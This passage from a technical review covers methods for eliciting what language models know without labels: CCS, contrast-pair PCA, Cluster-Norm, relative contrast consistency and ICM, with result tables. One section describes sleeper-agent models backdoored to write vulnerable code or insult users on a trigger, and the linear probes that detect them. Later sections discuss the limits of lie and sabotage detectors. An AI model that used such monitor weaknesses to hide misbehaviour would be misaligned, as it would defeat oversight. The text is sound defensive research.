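| CCS | Alice's easy ones | Sign only | 54 |
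| PCA on differences | Alice's easy ones | Sign only | 54 |
| PCA on differences | All | Sign only | 36 |
| CCS | All | Sign only | 15 |

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89% of the gap. Contrast pairs added seven points to logistic regression and three to the mean difference. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because the probes on pairs read two activations at the answer token, while the others read one at the end of the prompt.

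Researchers can fit CCS to questions they cannot answer, but doing so lowered its score from 54% to 15% (last row), which counts against the original idea. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". Varied prompt wording also hurt CCS on one model, Mistral 7B. Mixing ten or more prompt templates lowered its score from 67% to −1%, while the score for logistic regression on pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought the CCS score back up to 52%.

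One advantage of CCS and PCA was that they rarely switched to Bob's answers when the name changed, as labelled probes in later layers sometimes did. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the labels cannot determine which of the two a probe learns. Mallen and colleagues mostly avoided this switching by using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at its best layer.

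Because Alice is always right, a probe that keeps giving correct answers in Bob's contexts could be detecting the truth or what Alice would answer. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not switch to the model's output in Alice's contexts either, which suggests that the model represents both sets of answers at once. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' argument that models can have several truth-like features. In these experiments, the labels determined which of these features the probe found.

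Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of untruthful answers. It records how probe outputs at all layers vary on Alice's easy questions, then flags unusual combinations. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worse on datasets where the model answered similarly for both names, so it was probably detecting more than the name "Bob".

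### Detectors built from generic questions

A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described linear detectors for such models. The detectors were built from pairs of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They predicted misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the type of misbehaviour, and they worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for two quite different behaviours, writing vulnerable code and insulting the user.

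The detector needs very little labelling, since the researcher only has to know that "yes" is the answer that admits danger. It also uses the pairs in the opposite way to CCS, because it relies on the difference between "yes" and "no" that CCS removes. With a single question, the "yes" and "no" groups contain one text each, so CCS's centring would subtract everything and leave nothing to search.

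Anthropic attributes the high accuracy to sleeper agents representing very prominently whether they are about to misbehave. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that these models may be too simple a test. Training a model to switch sharply between two behaviours could create a prominent direction, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have one. Anthropic could measure the accuracy only because it knew which prompts triggered the misbehaviour.

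Later work examines how many labelled examples a probe needs. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares balanced training sets with sets that have many more negative than positive examples. With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by an average of 0.055 on MASK, a test of whether models lie. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was only 0.007. On a spam dataset that differed from the training data, the extra negatives slightly reduced the share of spam that the probes caught. Such methods reduce the number of lies that someone has to identify, but they still require a few.

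### Why labelled probes can be useful anyway

A company may produce far more model output than people can read, even though a person could judge any single piece of it. People can then label a sample of the kind of case the company cares about, and a probe can extend those labels to the rest with little extra effort. The probe doesn't need to be more accurate than the model's own answers. Mallen and colleagues point out that it helps if the probe makes different errors. If the model's answers and the probe are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%.

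The original problem concerns questions that people cannot judge. If the truth and a careful expert's conclusion agree on every labelled question, a probe trained on those labels may track either one. More such labels would not settle which, because the two could differ only on questions that have no labels.

The results on Bob's hard questions are evidence that probes trained on easy cases tend to generalize towards truth, though Mallen and colleagues could test this only on questions with known answers. Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers and used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The AUROC was 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8B version. They also applied such a probe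 to political statements, with a prompt that asked whether each one was factually correct. The probe's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues remark in a post on related experiments, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, that training on easy cases "doesn't work that well" when the hard cases differ enough.

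### Normalizing within clusters

The other line of work tries to repair the search without adding labels. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) sort the pairs into clusters, apply CCS's centring within each cluster, and also divide by the spread. They cluster the pairs by the average of each pair's two activations. Averaging should cancel the components for truth and the answer word, which change sign between the two texts, and leave what the texts share, such as an added "Banana".

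The earlier worked example shows why this can succeed where ordinary centring fails. The "Yes" activation was (1, t, 1.5h), where t records which answer is right and h records the added word. Every pair in the "Banana" cluster has h = +1, while t is +1 for one question and −1 for the other. The average "Yes" activation in the cluster is therefore (1, 0, 1.5), and subtracting it leaves (0, t, 0), which removes the distractor but keeps the truth component.

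Laurito and colleagues repeated two experiments by Farquhar and colleagues on film reviews, using Mistral-7B. The table gives the average accuracy in identifying the review's sentiment.

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary centring (%) | Clusters (%) | Logistic regression, with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random added words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random added words | PCA on differences | 51 | 81 | 94 |
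| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA on differences | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Clustering removed much of the damage in three of the four cases. Laurito and colleagues also found the original problem less severe than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On three models, they could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice, and CCS was accurate with or without clustering.

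The same algebra shows a weakness in the method. A model that has just read a glowing review probably represents its sentiment in both texts of the pair, so the average may contain the right answer. If the clusters separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, t is constant within each cluster. For t = +1, the average "Yes" activation is (1, 1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 1.5h), which removes the truth and keeps the distractor. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no information about knowledge, and say this seems to hold in practice. Whether clustering removes the distractor or the truth therefore depends on which is more prominent in the averages, so the original difficulty with prominence remains.

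They also say that clustering does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. On a set of true and false claims, CCS with clustering was 65% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". The figures were nearly identical without clustering. Canavan and colleagues later tried clustering on maths problems in which a professor suggests one of two answers at random, and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA.

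### Relative contrast consistency

Schouten and Bloem changed the objective instead of the data. CCS's consistency term keeps the sum of the two activations in a pair small. But this sum is also close to zero along any direction in which the activations hardly vary, and such a direction carries little information. Schouten and Bloem therefore look for relative contrast consistency, meaning that the sum is small compared with how much the individual activations vary.

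Let X and Y be the positions of the two texts along a direction of length one. One version of the objective subtracts the individual variation from that of the sum, added up over all pairs:

Σ(X + Y)² − Σ(X² + Y²) = 2ΣXY

The result is lowest when X and Y have large values of opposite sign. This is the consistency term from the PCA identity without the confidence term. For the earlier pairs at 3 and 0 and at 1 and −1, it gives 0 and −2, so unlike PCA it prefers the consistent pair. The other version divides instead of subtracting:

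Σ(X + Y)² / Σ(X² + Y²)

This ratio is 0 if the two values are always opposite, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are identical.

Finding the best direction for either version is an eigenvalue problem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly, without training or a random starting point. This produces a list of directions (eigenvectors) ranked by their eigenvalues, which measure contrast consistency. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS's accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 random starts, with a median of 86%. The subtraction version gives 82% and the ratio version 73% every time, so both are more reliable than CCS but less accurate than its median run.

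The eigenvalues also help diagnose a dataset. For Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, which suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature. For COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two stand out, and the top direction predicts the right answer barely better than chance. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples furthest along this direction and found that it tracked whether an option was pleasant. In one example, a host served dinner, and the options were that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs (68%).

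The list can separate features that a single probe would mix together. On statements about cities, with and without negations, the first three directions tracked the truth of the statement, the truth of its unnegated version and the presence of a negation. Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to find separate directions for reading and steering, but both versions of the objective make the two identical.

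None of this solves the identification problem. In the worked example, the subtraction version gives −2 per pair for truth and −4.5 for the distractor, so the distractor comes first. The ratio is 0 for both, so they tie. The list does reduce thousands of possible directions to a few candidates, much as Burns had suggested doing by listing a model's truth-like features. Someone then has to recognize the right one. Schouten and Bloem did so by reading examples and checking labels, but these methods may not work on questions that no human can answer.

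### Coherence without activation pairs

Burns returned to the problem at Anthropic, as a coauthor of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). The method in this paper, internal coherence maximization (ICM), uses no activations and no probes. It searches for a set of labels that fit together, using the probabilities that a pretrained model gives to each label. The score of a set of labels is

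α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. To compute the first part, the researcher shows the model all the other examples with their labels and records how probable it finds the remaining one. This is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can pick up. The second part counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that both have the label "true". Without it, the search could score well by giving every example the same label.

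There are too many combinations of labels for any computer to try, so the search starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, which helps it recover from a bad start.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two claims and their reversals: that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. Contradiction counting only requires each claim and its reversal to have opposite labels. The model's concept of harmlessness links honesty with correct code, so the two original claims should have the same label. The model also assigns "true" a higher probability than "false" for both. The CCS loss did not favour a labelling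 over its reverse in this way.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels ICM had produced and compared them with models fine-tuned on labels from outside.

| Task | CCS (%) | ICM (%) | Outside labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this maths solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

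ICM nearly matched the outside labels in the first two rows, which are the benchmark's correct answers, and beat those in the third, which are single human judgements. Its lead over CCS is harder to interpret, because CCS fits one direction while fine-tuning changes the model.

The result closest to the original aim comes from a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human annotators correctly picked the man's post 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on the correct labels, and prompting with the human labels did much worse. ICM, which uses no labels, therefore brought out an ability in the model that human labels would have failed to bring out. Wen and colleagues could check the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender.

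They also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, it matched a version trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. In an earlier version of the work, published on Anthropic's alignment site, they used Claude 3.5 Haiku and made the stronger claim that the unsupervised assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons.

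ICM keeps the aim of CCS and part of its reasoning. Two opposed statements still constrain each other, but through their labels. This constraint matters less than it did in Burns's original argument. Removing it made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, though on Alpaca it made the search collapse to a single label nearly every time. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability more important. Equally accurate labels with random errors produced worse results than ICM's labels, so coherence mattered as well as accuracy.

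### What coherence identifies

A set of labels can be coherent without being true. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model did not already associate quality with the sun, so the search could not find that rule. Truth may be more prominent in a model than a preference for poems that mention the sun, but other features are prominent too, and the search could find one of those instead.

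*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports that ICM can recover the values of different personas, such as people from particular countries, about as well as correct labels can. The benefit was large for Turkey and Jordan but not significant for Nigeria or Russia. This result is a success for the practical goal of representing many viewpoints, but it raises a concern about using coherence to identify knowledge. If many personas have coherent sets of answers, coherence alone is not enough to determine which set is true.

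Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why such methods work at all. They argue that the supervision is already present in what the model learned from its pretraining text. They define coherence as the log probability of a whole set of answers, with each answer conditioned on the ones before it, whereas ICM conditions each label on all the others. For a method that combines coherence with N labelled examples, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

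accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

where G is larger the less probable the model finds the correct answers. The guarantee is therefore best when the model already finds the truth probable. With no labels, N is zero and the bound says nothing, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for that case. The formula also suggests how coherence could fail. If a common human misconception is more probable than the truth under the pretrained model, the most coherent answers may contain the misconception. Burns had the same worry in 2022 about "what a human would say".

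### Stress tests in 2026

Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most prominent feature, the training sets were balanced and every question had an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties. They used a method that needs less compute in place of ICM, repeatedly feeding a model's own labels back to it as examples. Shrivastava and colleagues had found that the two methods give labels of similar accuracy.

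Adding the professor's random suggestion to the maths problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Changing the punctuation of one of the two solutions usually lowered it by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Accuracy seems to fall further when the distractor is more prominent. The methods failed most clearly on the political statements. With a prompt that asked about factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes followed political leaning more closely than correctness.

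Unbalanced data had less predictable effects. When every maths solution in the training set was wrong, CCS and PCA did at least as well as on balanced data, although centring should have removed the truth signal. When every solution was right, they did much worse, as expected. When 99% or 100% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, much as they would be in a search for rare sabotage, no method that learned from that set had an AUROC above 0.75.

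The third dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but all of those without labels from the task itself were about as confident on the opinions. A user could not have relied on the confidence scores to tell which questions the model could answer.

Canavan and colleagues also tried to combine the two lines of work by training a probe on the CCS loss and on labels from an easy task at once. Another attempt combined up to 256 probes in the hope that some of them would track truth. Both methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures in real use may be silent. Suppose someone uses such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways no human would notice. They have no known cases to test it on, and may learn that it doesn't work only after it has missed something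 serious.
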